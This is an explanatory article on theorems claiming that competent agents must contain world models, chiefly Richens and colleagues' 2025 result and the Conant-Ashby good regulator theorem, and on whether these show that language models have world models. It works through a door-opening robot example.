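# World-model necessity theorems and the debate over whether language models have world models

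## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a system's internal model of how its environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to an early design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Researchers disagree about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have world models. These systems learn by predicting the next fragment of a text. Since 2025, one side of the dispute has had a mathematical argument.

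That argument comes from four researchers at Google DeepMind. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent which does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. A summary for general readers, *General agents need world models*, puts it as "there is no capability without understanding". Richens and colleagues also say the result supports the hypothesis that implicit world models explain the unexpected abilities of large pretrained systems. Applied to language models, the argument is that these systems complete long tasks, so they must contain a model of the settings in which they complete them.

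Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, holds the opposite view. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost no current system that acts in the world can predict the results of its actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). LeCun has a stake in the answer, because his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models by another method. Zidan and colleagues likewise write that language models generally lack a lasting representation of the state of the world.

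The two claims contradict each other only if "world model" means the same thing in both, and often it does not.

### Three senses of "world model"

Suppose a robot faces a door with a sticky latch. If the door is shut, pushing it opens it 7 times in 10 and leaves it shut the other 3. If the door is open, pulling it always shuts it. Pushing an open door or pulling a shut one changes nothing.

In the weakest sense of the term, the robot has a world model if it has a state representation, meaning something inside it that differs depending on whether the door is open or shut. This representation need not include any information about what a push would do. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use "world model" in this sense in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and leave the effects of actions to future work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that reduces a real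 living room to its own position on a floor plan.

A predictor supplies more information: given "shut" and "push", it returns a probability of 0.7 for "open" and 0.3 for "shut". Richens and colleagues use "world model" in this sense, following reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. They define it as any approximation of the environment's true transition probabilities whose error stays within a stated bound. The unqualified term "world model" is best kept for this sense, since the theorems are about it.

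In the most demanding sense, a world model is a simulator that the robot uses for planning. The robot predicts the results of courses of action that it has not taken. It calculates that two pushes give a 91% chance of an open door (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), compares that with taking the long way round, and then moves. *From Tokens to States* (2026) describes planning as repeated queries to the transition function, which build up an imagined trajectory before the agent commits to a real action. *False Prophets* (2026) points out that the prediction does not require anyone to carry out the candidate action.

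A robot could register that the door is shut without having any estimate of what a push will do. It could also have habits so well tuned that an outsider could work out the 0.7 from its behaviour, even though the robot never simulates the outcome of a push. The literature does not consistently separate these cases. Zidan and colleagues distinguish a narrow usage, meaning a learned transition function plus a reward predictor, from a broad one that covers general-purpose simulators able to support counterfactual reasoning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and adopts a definition broad enough to cover all three senses.

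The theorems prove that a predictor exists. Richens and colleagues state that their result places a world model in the agent's policy, the rule by which it acts, and does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. They also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent "knows". Their proof does not establish a state representation in any interesting sense, because it assumes that the agent's input contains the whole state at every step.

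The critics' denials fall elsewhere on this scale. Zidan and colleagues deny that language models have a persistent state representation and doubt that they can plan over long horizons. Someone who denies only the planning can accept the whole theorem. LeCun cannot do so as easily, because he says these systems fail to predict the outcomes of their actions, which amounts to denying that they have the predictor. If a language-model agent met the theorem's conditions, he would be wrong about that agent.

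### What would count as finding one

Li and colleagues also describe how to check a neural network for a state representation. Their set-up consists of a world, an observation of it (say, the robot's camera image), and the network's internal activations and output. They count the activations as containing a world model if a simple function, typically a linear one, maps them to a simplified description of the world. Researchers call a trained function of this kind a probe. For the robot, a probe would map the activations to "shut" or "open".

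That alone is too easy to satisfy, so they add conditions:

- The model must be learned. If a red lamp on the door lights whenever it is shut, a simple function of the camera image already gives the answer, and the network has done nothing of interest.
- It must be emergent, meaning that no simple function of the output gives the answer either. A network trained to report "shut" or "open" is bound to have the information somewhere.
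- It must be causal. If an experimenter overwrites the internal "shut" with "open", the robot should behave as if the door were open.
- It may be only local, holding for this corridor and failing in the next building. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

These tests deliberately look inside the network. Li and colleagues give the case of a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position perfectly from a stored table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game. Richens and colleagues, by contrast, look only at behaviour. Their procedure takes the policy as its sole input, so a vast table that paired every situation and goal with the right action would pass. They also object to using the causal test to prove that a world model exists. They argue that expecting sensible behaviour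 after an intervention is close to assuming a causal world model at the start, which makes the proof circular.

So the parties can disagree about whether a system has a world model even when they agree on every fact about it. Whether the table has one depends on how the term is defined. It is more useful to ask whether a language model resembles the table, which is an empirical question.

### Agents, goals and regret

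In the theorems, an environment consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For the door, S is {shut, open}, A is {push, pull}, and P(open|shut, push) = 0.7. Richens and colleagues assume that both sets are finite, that there are at least two actions, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, all of which are true of the door.

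A history is the record of states and actions so far, h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s). A policy π maps a history to the next action. It is deterministic if it always gives the same action for the same history, and stochastic if it assigns probabilities to the possible actions, written π(a|h). A goal-conditioned agent has a policy π(a|h, ψ) that also takes a goal ψ as input, so the agent can act differently on the same history when given different goals.

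A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. The robot can achieve "the door is eventually open" with certainty by pushing until the door opens, but its best possible chance of achieving "the door is open at the next step" is 0.7. Simple goals can be put in sequence to make harder ones, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal depth, n. "Open at step 1, shut at step 2, and open again at step 3" has depth 3, and the best achievable chance is 0.7 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.49.

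Regret, or the failure rate δ, measures how far an agent falls short of that best chance. An agent has regret of at most δ on a goal ψ if

P(ψ achieved | π) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest P(ψ achieved) that any policy can reach.

Suppose the robot must open the door in one step, and its policy is to push 9 times in 10 and otherwise pull. It succeeds 63% of the time. No policy can succeed more than 70% of the time, and 63% is nine-tenths of that, so the robot's regret is only 0.1. Regret measures an agent's shortcomings separately from the difficulty of its environment.

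The proofs rely mainly on either-or goals, which offer two incompatible plans, and the agent's first action commits it to one of them. For example, a robot may be told either to push now and have the door open at once, or to pull first, then push and have the door stay shut. The best chances of success are 0.7 for the first plan and 0.3 for the second. A robot that starts with a pull has a regret of 1 − 0.3/0.7, about 0.57, so any deterministic robot with a tighter bound than that must start with a push. An observer who does not know the odds, but knows that the robot has zero regret and sees it push first, can infer that pushing opens the door at least half the time. Deeper goals of the same type narrow the estimate further. The term "extraction" refers to estimating transition probabilities from choices alone.

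An environment is partially observable when the agent's current observation does not determine the true state. Suppose that, instead of the latch sticking, a caretaker locks the door on 3 days in 10, and the camera shows the same shut door either way. The first push still works 7 times in 10. After one failure, a second push is useless, whereas with the sticky latch it would again have a 0.7 chance of working. The robot now has to act on its history of observations and actions, because the current image does not show whether the door is locked. Richens and colleagues proved their theorem for deterministic agents that see the full state, and Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to stochastic agents and partial observability.

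### How a language model becomes an agent

An autoregressive language model does one thing. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) × p(x₁|x₀) × … × p(xₙ|x₀, …, xₙ₋₁).

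Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular disposition to help anyone. They then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's outputs by human judgement or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable.

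A language model only emits text, so to make it an agent, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, ordinary software that gives it tools, memory and a loop. When a language model controls the robot, for example, the scaffold writes the goal ("get the door open") and a list of permitted commands into the model's input. The model generates "push". The scaffold detects the command, stops the generation, moves the robot's arm, and appends the result as text: "The door did not move." The model continues from the extended text, perhaps with "push" again, until it produces a final message or the scaffold cuts it off. In the computer-terminal case that *False Prophets* describes, the action is a typed command and the observation is the text the terminal displays next.

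Seen this way, the agent has a policy in the formal sense: the text so far holds the goal and the history, and the probabilities over the next command are π(a|h, ψ). Zhu points out a consequence that bears on the critics' claim. Suppose a model is trained to predict every token in records of an agent at work, each written as a goal followed by alternating observations and actions. The model learns a policy by predicting the action tokens, and by predicting the observation tokens it also learns what follows from an action, which is a world model over observations. From enough records of robots and sticky doors, a next-token predictor could learn that "the door opened" follows "push" 7 times in 10.

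The training objective therefore does not rule out a world model. Zhu adds that it does not guarantee one either, because a model can produce plausible sequences and still predict badly over many steps or when an agent does something unfamiliar. Critics who object that "it only predicts the next token" also need evidence about what the training text leaves out or what training fails to extract from it.

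The dispute also depends on what counts as the environment. *From Tokens to States* treats the token sequence as the state and the choice of the next token as the action, and the transition simply appends that token. Under this definition, every language model fits the world-model formalism, but the dynamics are trivial because they leave out the door. The theorem's assumptions also fail. The set of possible sequences is infinite, and the agent can never return to an earlier state because no action removes a token. The theorem bears on language models in an interesting way only if the environment is what the model's commands act on.

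### The positions and where they part

One camp argues that capable language models contain world models because they succeed at many long tasks. Critics argue that a next-token predictor has no adequate model of what actions do, because of how it is trained and on what data. Others accept the proofs of the necessity theorems but doubt that they apply to existing language models, because the theorems assume an idealised agent that none of these models is known to match.

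Much of the disagreement is about whether a language model meets the theorem's description of an agent. In the theorem, the goal is a separate input, while a language model receives it as more text, which it might treat as an instruction or as a document to continue. The model's actions are usually random draws, which might make the 0.7 harder to recover from its choices or might mean that there is no such figure to recover. The model has also learned about doors from what people write about them, and LeCun argues in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* that text and tokenised images miss most of what makes the physical world work.

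Other disagreements concern how to interpret a system's successes. A regret bound covers every goal in a set, but a real system may open ninety-nine doors and fail absurdly at the hundredth. If the scaffold keeps a file of notes that includes the line "this door opens about 7 times in 10", the world model may be partly in the file. The theorems may also apply differently to base models, which developers have trained only to continue text, than to models trained with reinforcement learning to succeed at tasks.

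## The case that broad competence requires a world model

Richens and colleagues took up an old argument about whether an intelligent machine needs a model of its surroundings. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting alone. Engineers call such an agent model-free, because it learns what to do without a component dedicated to predicting what happens next. Model-free agents can be very capable. *General agents need world models*, the poster that Richens and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the robot controllers RT-2 and π0 as examples. Its theorem concerns what such an agent must have learned, whether or not anyone intended it.

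### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and unchanging, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent can always observe the true state. The agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy whose failure rate is at most δ on every goal of depth n or less, for some n greater than 1. The proof does not depend on the agent's architecture or training, or assume that its preferences are consistent. A separate proof shows that an agent that is good only at getting immediate results need not have a world model.

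For any such agent, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P = P(s′|s,a), with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

The error bound is largest for an outcome with probability P = 0.5 and falls to zero for outcomes that always or never happen. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the goal depth n increases. A higher failure rate δ enlarges the bound, but as long as δ is below 1, deep enough goals make it arbitrarily small. For small δ and large n, a tighter bound shrinks like δ/√n + 1/n.

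Richens and colleagues conclude that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. A planner can compute a good policy from the model, and by the theorem, anyone with the policy can compute the model to within the error.

### The first move as a bet

Suppose the latch is now stiffer, so a push opens the shut door only 35% of the time. An experimenter knows the robot is competent and wants to find that probability just by watching the robot's choices.

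The experimenter sets an either-or goal. The robot has to push the shut door 20 times, closing it again each time it opens, and the door must open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot has to commit to one of these outcomes with its first move. If it pushes, only "at most k" will count as success, and if it pulls, only "more than k" will count. This first move is a signal and does not count as one of the 20 pushes. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) calls it a marker action.

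After the signal, the robot has no interesting decisions left. It must push whenever the door is shut and get the door shut whenever it is open. Because every state is reachable from every other and the goal has no deadline, the robot can always manage to shut the door eventually, however many tries that takes. So skill makes no difference to the count. The number of openings, X, follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in 20 tosses of a coin that lands heads 35% of the time:

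P(X = r) = C(20, r) × 0.35ʳ × 0.65²⁰⁻ʳ,

where C(20, r) is the number of ways to choose which r of the 20 attempts succeed. The best possible chance of meeting "at most k" is P(X ≤ k), and the best possible chance of meeting "more than k" is P(X > k). To prove this for any environment, Richens and colleagues imagine giving the agent an extra action that returns it to the starting state in a single step. They work out the best that such an agent could do, and then show that an ordinary agent can do equally well by taking the long way back.

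This argument depends on the robot having no deadline. If it had only five minutes, its odds of success would also depend on how quickly it could shut the door, so its first move would no longer be evidence about the latch alone.

The experimenter can use the regret bound to infer an inequality from the robot's signal. If the robot signals "at most k", then P(X ≤ k) must be at least (1−δ) × P(X > k), because otherwise its chance of success would be further below the best achievable chance than its failure rate allows. If it signals "more than k", then P(X > k) must be at least (1−δ) × P(X ≤ k). The robot is deterministic, so the experimenter needs to ask only once. If a third action were available, the robot could not open with it, because it would have no chance of success, which any failure rate below 1 rules out.

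The last step is to vary k. When k is 0, "more than k" is almost certain to be the better bet, and when k is 20 it is impossible. Somewhere in between, the robot switches to signaling "at most k". The smallest k at which it does so is the switching point, k\*. For a robot with zero regret, k\* is the median of the binomial distribution, which lies within one of the mean, 20 × P, so k\*/20 is an estimate of P.

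A robot with some regret may switch a little early or late, but only within limits. The two inequalities on either side of the switch imply that P(X ≤ k\*) and P(X ≥ k\*) are both at least (1−δ)/(2−δ). That is one half when δ is 0, and about 0.47 when δ is 0.1. A standard result, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, limits how far from its mean a distribution can put that much probability. For N attempts it gives

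|k\*/N − P| ≤ √( P(1−P) / (N(1−δ)) ).

Each attempt uses two sub-goals (reach the shut door and push it, then get the required result), and the signal adds one more, so a goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1. Substituting that depth for n in the theorem's formula gives the same bound.

### The stiff latch worked through

With P = 0.35 and 20 attempts, the chances near the switching point are as follows.

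| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% | pull |
| 6 | 41.7% | 58.3% | pull |
| 7 | 60.1% | 39.9% | push |
| 8 | 76.2% | 23.8% | push |

An optimal robot switches between k = 6 and k = 7. Richens and colleagues' published algorithm divides the halfway point, 6.5, by 20 to get an estimate of 0.325. Their proof of the general bound uses the switching point itself, 7/20, or 0.35, which is exactly right in this case. This estimate is also nearer the middle of the range of latch probabilities, about 0.328 to 0.377, for which an optimal robot would switch in the same place. The two estimates differ by half an attempt, which becomes negligible as the number of attempts grows.

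The estimate stays accurate even when the robot performs well below the optimum. Choosing "at most 6" would give the robot a 41.7% chance of success when it could have had 58.3%, which requires a failure rate of at least 0.28. Any robot with a lower failure rate has to switch exactly where the optimal one does. At a failure rate of 0.5, the robot can choose either way at k = 6 and k = 7, but it still has no choice at 5 or 8. The published algorithm then returns 0.275, 0.325 or 0.375, so the estimate is within 0.075 of the latch's odds even if the robot succeeds only half as often as it could.

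### How much the bound guarantees

The guarantee is looser than that example suggests, because the bound must cover the worst case. For goals of depth 51, which allow 25 attempts, and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound for an outcome with P = 0.5 is √(0.25 / (25 × 0.9)), or about 0.11. An experimenter who got an estimate of 0.5 could be sure only that the true probability was roughly between 0.4 and 0.6. To reduce the bound to 0.01 at the same failure rate, the robot would have to be competent at goals with more than 5,500 sequential sub-goals.

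For rare outcomes, the absolute error is small but the relative error is large. If P = 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability being estimated. Suppose that one push in a hundred knocks the door off its hinges, and that someone rehangs it each time. There is a 78% chance that this never happens in 25 pushes, so an optimal robot will bet on "at most k" for every k, including zero, and the proof's estimate will be 0. The robot would make the same bets about any accident with a probability below about 0.027, including an impossible one. Richens and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that an agent with some regret or a limited horizon needs only a relatively sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

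Depth can make up for a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9, the bound for P = 0.5 at depth 51 is a nearly useless 0.32, but at depth 451 it is back to 0.11. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, stresses that the error falls like 1/√n "even for agents that usually fail". This is a large part of the theorem's appeal to people who think that today's imperfect systems have world models. The theorem does not require a system to be reliable, but it does require the shortfall to be bounded on every goal that the proof uses. If the robot has no chance of achieving one of those goals, even though the goal is achievable, δ is 1 and the formula puts no limit on the error.

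### What the experimenter has to supply

The theorem assumes an agent that is competent at all goals up to depth n, and Cifuentes calculates that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The proof needs far fewer, because for each transition it uses only the series of bets in which k increases. Nayebi puts the total for a whole environment on the order of n × |A| × |S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions to estimate, so 25 attempts at each would take about 50,000 goals. Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search for the switching point reduces the number of goals needed, in this example to about five per transition.

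Each of these goals is still complicated to write out. The bet on 20 pushes covers every order in which they can succeed or fail, over a million sequences. Cifuentes proved that goals offering just two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster, like (log n)/n. For example, the experimenter might ask the robot to choose between 20 failures in a row and r openings in a row. With the stiff latch, an optimal robot prefers 8 openings to 20 failures, and 20 failures to 9 openings, so P is between 0.346 and 0.365.

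The drawback is that the robot must choose between two plans that are both very unlikely to succeed. Eight openings in a row happen about once in 4,400 tries, and 20 failures about once in 5,500. Competence at such goals is well defined, but confirming it from the robot's record of successes would take many thousands of trials.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using an agent's Q-values instead of its choices. Q-values are the agent's estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring for a given goal. Under certain conditions on the goals and rewards, they determine a unique world model, and when the Q-values are exact, that model is the true one. Agents trained with only a handful of goals often encoded the transition probabilities with high precision. The method requires access to the Q-values, which the agent's behaviour alone does not provide.

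Richens and colleagues describe their method as unsupervised because the experimenter does not have to fit anything to the agent. Since it uses no probe, it avoids a problem they raise with probing methods, which is that it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent or in the probe. But besides the policy, the published algorithm needs a state, an action, an outcome and a second action to serve as the other signal. Someone has already decided that the door's states are "shut" and "open" and that the available actions are "push" and "pull". The method measures how the robot's choices reflect probabilities defined over that list, but it doesn't show whether the robot divides up the world in the same way.

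The experimenter must also know which goal the robot is pursuing. The paper presents its result as a complement to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a model, and the theorem derives the model from a policy and a goal. The policy alone does not determine the model or the goal because, as *Math for AI safety* puts it, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a model with a goal. If the robot starts with a push, the reason might be that the latch is stiff or that the robot misunderstood the goal.

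An agent's competence has to be established independently of the extraction procedure. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent does not meet the regret bound in the real environment, one can construct another environment, with at least one different transition probability, in which the same policy would meet it. An extraction procedure applied to an incompetent agent will therefore still produce estimates, but they may describe the wrong environment.

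Richens and colleagues also consider a version of the theorem in which the agent is nearly optimal relative to its own beliefs, whatever they are. The same algorithm then recovers those beliefs. This version assumes that the agent has a world model, so it cannot be evidence that one exists. The main theorem instead assumes competence, which Richens and colleagues think is easier to defend because people can measure it.

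Like Cifuentes, Nayebi extends the result, replacing the bound on every goal with a bound on average regret. Nayebi also cites *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026), by Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair, and groups it with work that recovers a model explicitly when the agent sees everything. As its title indicates, the paper deals with agents that are optimal for a reward.

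### New goals and new environments

Before the 2025 theorem, Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent able to solve a decision task robustly, meaning that it continues to do well when the environment changes, must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, however its developers trained it. A causal model represents which variables influence which, so it can predict what will happen if somebody interferes with one of them. *Math for AI safety* notes that the extraction algorithm behind the 2024 theorem relies on unlimited exact queries to the policy, and it lists the recovery of world models from behaviour among its open problems.

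The 2024 theorem concerns coping with new environments, and the 2025 theorem concerns achieving new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and colleagues show that the first ability requires strictly more knowledge. Suppose a lamp over a door comes on at the same instant whenever a push opens the door. A robot that knows the joint probabilities of door and lamp can plan perfectly for any goal involving either, without knowing whether the opening door switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit releases the door, because both explanations fit the same probabilities. If an electrician then disconnects the lamp, the direction of cause and effect matters. A robot that can adapt to the change must have known that direction, but a robot that is only good at many goals in the original building might not have.

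The 2025 theorem yields some causal knowledge. Nayebi places this knowledge on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, in which the second level concerns the effects of interventions and the third concerns what would have happened if things had been different. If the transition probabilities describe the effects of choosing an action, a competent agent's policy encodes answers to second-level questions.

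A competent agent's policy does not, in general, encode answers to counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In a version of Nayebi's example, a robot can push a door with either hand, each hand works half the time, and a hidden coin toss decides the result. In one world, both hands would work on heads and neither would on tails. In the other, only the left hand would work on heads and only the right on tails. The transition probabilities are the same in both worlds, so a perfect agent could make the same choices in both. But if the left hand has just succeeded, the right hand would also have succeeded in the first world and would have failed in the second.

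If a language-model agent completes many different tasks within one software system, that is evidence, at most, that it can predict how that system behaves. To conclude that it also understands what causes what, we would need evidence that it still performs well when someone changes how the system works.

### What the authors conclude about AI

Richens and colleagues argue from the theorem that an agent can't learn to generalise to long tasks without learning a world model, and that the accuracy of this model limits what the agent can do. Model-free training was attractive because it seemed to avoid the hard work of learning how a complicated environment behaves, but they argue that this work is unavoidable. In the poster, they summarise this as "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and urge researchers to concentrate on learning good world models.

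The proof doesn't fully support the slogan. If a model-free method produces a broadly competent agent, the theorem implies that it has also produced a world model, so the theorem is no reason to expect such methods to fail. The case for explicitly training a world model has to rest on the other advantages listed in the paper, such as needing less data and being easier to plan with and inspect.

They also describe how the theorem would explain the unexpected abilities of large pretrained systems. To keep regret low across many training tasks, a system must learn an implicit world model. A world model is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, so the system could then perform tasks it never practised. The proof needs only a small set of simple goals, so they suggest that learning certain sets of easy tasks gives a system enough knowledge to generalise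 to any task.

The weak point is the phrase "in principle". An experimenter could extract the latch's odds from a table that lists only the right first move for each of the diagnostic bets about the door, but the table would be no use to a robot with a different goal. For the knowledge to carry over, the system has to be organised so that what it learned from one goal is available for others. Neural networks may well be organised that way, but this theorem is not evidence that they are.

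The authors did not test a language model, and they do not claim that any existing model meets the regret bound. Their experiments used agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where extraction worked well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. To conclude that a given language model has a world model, one must add the premise that the model, acting in some environment, falls short of the best achievable performance by only a bounded amount on the relevant goals.

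The argument also does not hold in reverse. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could learn a great deal about its environment and still violate the bound, for instance because it plans badly. In that case their algorithm might miss knowledge that a probe of the agent's internals would find. So a language model's failures at long tasks do not show that it lacks a world model, although they do remove this reason for thinking it has one.

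The authors see the theorem as useful for safety because it guarantees that people can extract an accurate world model from any sufficiently capable agent, even an opaque one, and use it to check the agent's plans. They add that the extracted model improves as the agent gets better at long tasks, which is when the dangers increase. But the extracted model may miss rare events that matter for safety. At depth 51, it may assign zero probability to a push breaking the door, even if that happens once in a hundred times.

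The paper's final conclusion, about the limits of AI, could be useful to the other side of the dispute. If broad competence requires an accurate model, then training a generally competent agent is at least as hard as learning how the world works. In domains that are too open or unpredictable to model, there can be no guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks, and it will have to do some of its learning on the job. The paper lists LeCun's 2022 proposal for machines built around explicit world models among the designs its result motivates. Someone who shares LeCun's view of current systems can therefore accept the proof and use it to predict that those systems will never be broadly competent. Their only disagreement with the paper would then be about how competent the systems are.

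## The good regulator theorem and what it does not show

The idea that good control requires a model is more than half a century older than the 2025 theorem. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, offered a proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports that the paper has over 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it proves what its title claims. Some writers now cite the theorem, or a later repair of it, as a reason to expect world models in language models.

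### What Conant and Ashby proved

For Conant and Ashby, a regulator is anything whose actions combine with the state of a system to produce an outcome. One example is an airport control tower, where the system includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. Write S for the state of the system, R for the regulator's action and Z for the outcome, with Z = ψ(R, S) for some fixed function ψ. Each state has a fixed probability p(S), and the regulator is specified by the probabilities p(R|S) of taking each action in each state. This assumes that the regulator responds to the true state.

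Conant and Ashby considered three measures of success: whether the outcome is in a set of good outcomes, whether a numerical error is small, and whether the outcome's entropy is small. They chose entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as it becomes less predictable. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as low as possible. By the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h from states to actions, so it always does the same thing in the same state.

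The proof is short, and the robot's door can illustrate it. Suppose the latch has jammed, so a push no longer opens the shut door. The robot finds the door open half the time and makes one move.

| Door before the move | After a push | After a pull |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | Shut | Shut |
| Open | Open | Shut |

If the robot pulls an open door 9 times in 10 and otherwise pushes it, the door ends up shut 95% of the time, and the entropy is about 0.29 bits. If it always pulls an open door, the door always ends up shut and the entropy is zero.

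The same argument works in general. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which always lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of those actions for each state leaves H(Z) unchanged and makes the regulator a function from states to actions. A robot that tosses a coin between pushing and pulling the shut door is still optimal, but Conant and Ashby would call it unnecessarily complex.

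They also assumed, to simplify the proof, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, as they do here. They admitted that one could apparently make almost any such claim about a "model" true by adjusting the definitions. They defined the regulator as a model of the system if its actions are the system's states as mapped by h.

### A "model" that distinguishes nothing

A robot that always pulls the door is optimal, because the door ends up shut either way. It also satisfies the theorem, with h(shut) = pull and h(open) = pull, so by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the door. But this robot does not need a camera, and nobody could tell from its actions whether the door had been open or shut.

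Another optimal robot pushes the shut door and pulls the open one. Its actions track the state, but a wire from a sensor to a motor could produce them. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI agents, makes the general objection that a regulator that just copies its input counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is. He suggests that the 1970 paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics.

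Using entropy as the measure of success causes a separate problem. Suppose the door's owner wants it open. With the latch jammed, the best the robot can do is push every time, which leaves the door open only in the half of cases when it was already open. The entropy is then 1 bit, the highest possible for two outcomes. A robot that always pulls leaves the door closed every time, so the entropy is zero and the theorem counts it as a good regulator, although the owner never gets what he wants. In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader describes a regulator that lets the streets fill with garbage because it can guarantee that outcome. Wentworth replied that one can turn the pursuit of any goal with a bounded payoff into an entropy problem by defining the outcome suitably, but he agreed that the original proof does not cover this construction.

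Richens and colleagues interpret the theorem in much the same way. They say it shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy, which they do not consider meaningful evidence of a model. Conant and Ashby, by contrast, concluded that there could no longer be any question whether the brain models its environment.

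### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth changes the problem so that the regulator has to remember something. It first sees an observation X and stores a summary of it, M. It then receives more information, Y, which determines the task it faces, and it must choose its action using only M and Y. The regulator has to achieve the highest possible expected payoff, and M must contain as little information as possible without reducing that payoff.

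Suppose the caretaker sometimes locks the door, and the robot can look at the car park only in the morning. If there is no vehicle, the chance that the door is locked is 10%. If the caretaker's bicycle is there, it is 30%, and if his van is there, it is 60%, whether he has parked on the left or the right. In the afternoon, the robot has to get to the other side of the door, and it can either try the door or take a detour. Going through an unlocked door takes no time, but a locked door wastes 10 minutes and the robot then has to take the detour. If the detour takes 10 minutes, the robot should try the door when the chance that it is locked is below 50%. If the detour takes only 2.5 minutes, the threshold is 20%.

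If the robot faces only the 10-minute detour, it needs to remember only whether the van was there. If it might also face the shorter detour, it needs to remember the bicycle too. It never needs to know which side the van was on. The smallest adequate memory has three values, one for each possible probability that the door is locked.

The proof generalises this example. A regulator's posterior is the probabilities it should assign to the possible states after seeing X. If two observations give the same posterior, the best action is the same in every task, so a minimal summary does not distinguish between them. Wentworth assumes that if the posteriors differ, the best actions differ in at least one possible task, so an optimal regulator must distinguish between the observations. M therefore corresponds one to one with the posterior P(S|X). For simplicity, Wentworth also assumes a single optimal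 strategy, but says the conclusion holds without this assumption.

This result describes what the regulator stores, whereas the 1970 theorem describes only how its actions depend on the state. It also rules out the trivial case in which the regulator's memory is the same whatever it observes, since such a memory fails if the tasks are varied enough. But a posterior over "locked" and "unlocked" represents only the door's state. The posterior would be a world model only if S were defined to include facts about how the door behaves, such as how often its latch sticks.

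The requirement that memory be minimal matters as much as the requirement that the tasks vary. If memory did not have to be minimal, the robot could store a photograph of the car park and work out the odds when it needed them. It would then perform perfectly without storing a posterior.

### The theorem in arguments about language models

The most common mistake is to take "model" to mean something that runs inside the system and imitates the world. *Every Good Regulator Must Be a Model*, an undated essay on a personal website, describes the 1970 proof accurately and notes that it covers only the simplest optimal regulators, but concludes that modelling is a "structural necessity" and that the 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues essentially restates the 1970 one. The two theorems have different conclusions. The robot that always pulls satisfies the 1970 theorem, yet an observer can learn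 nothing from its behaviour about what a push would do. The 2025 theorem limits the error in the transition probabilities that an observer can recover from a competent agent's choices.

*A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to learning systems in general and describes one-to-one mappings between the regulator and the system. The 1970 theorem does not guarantee such a mapping, since the robot that always pulls takes the same action in both states of the door.

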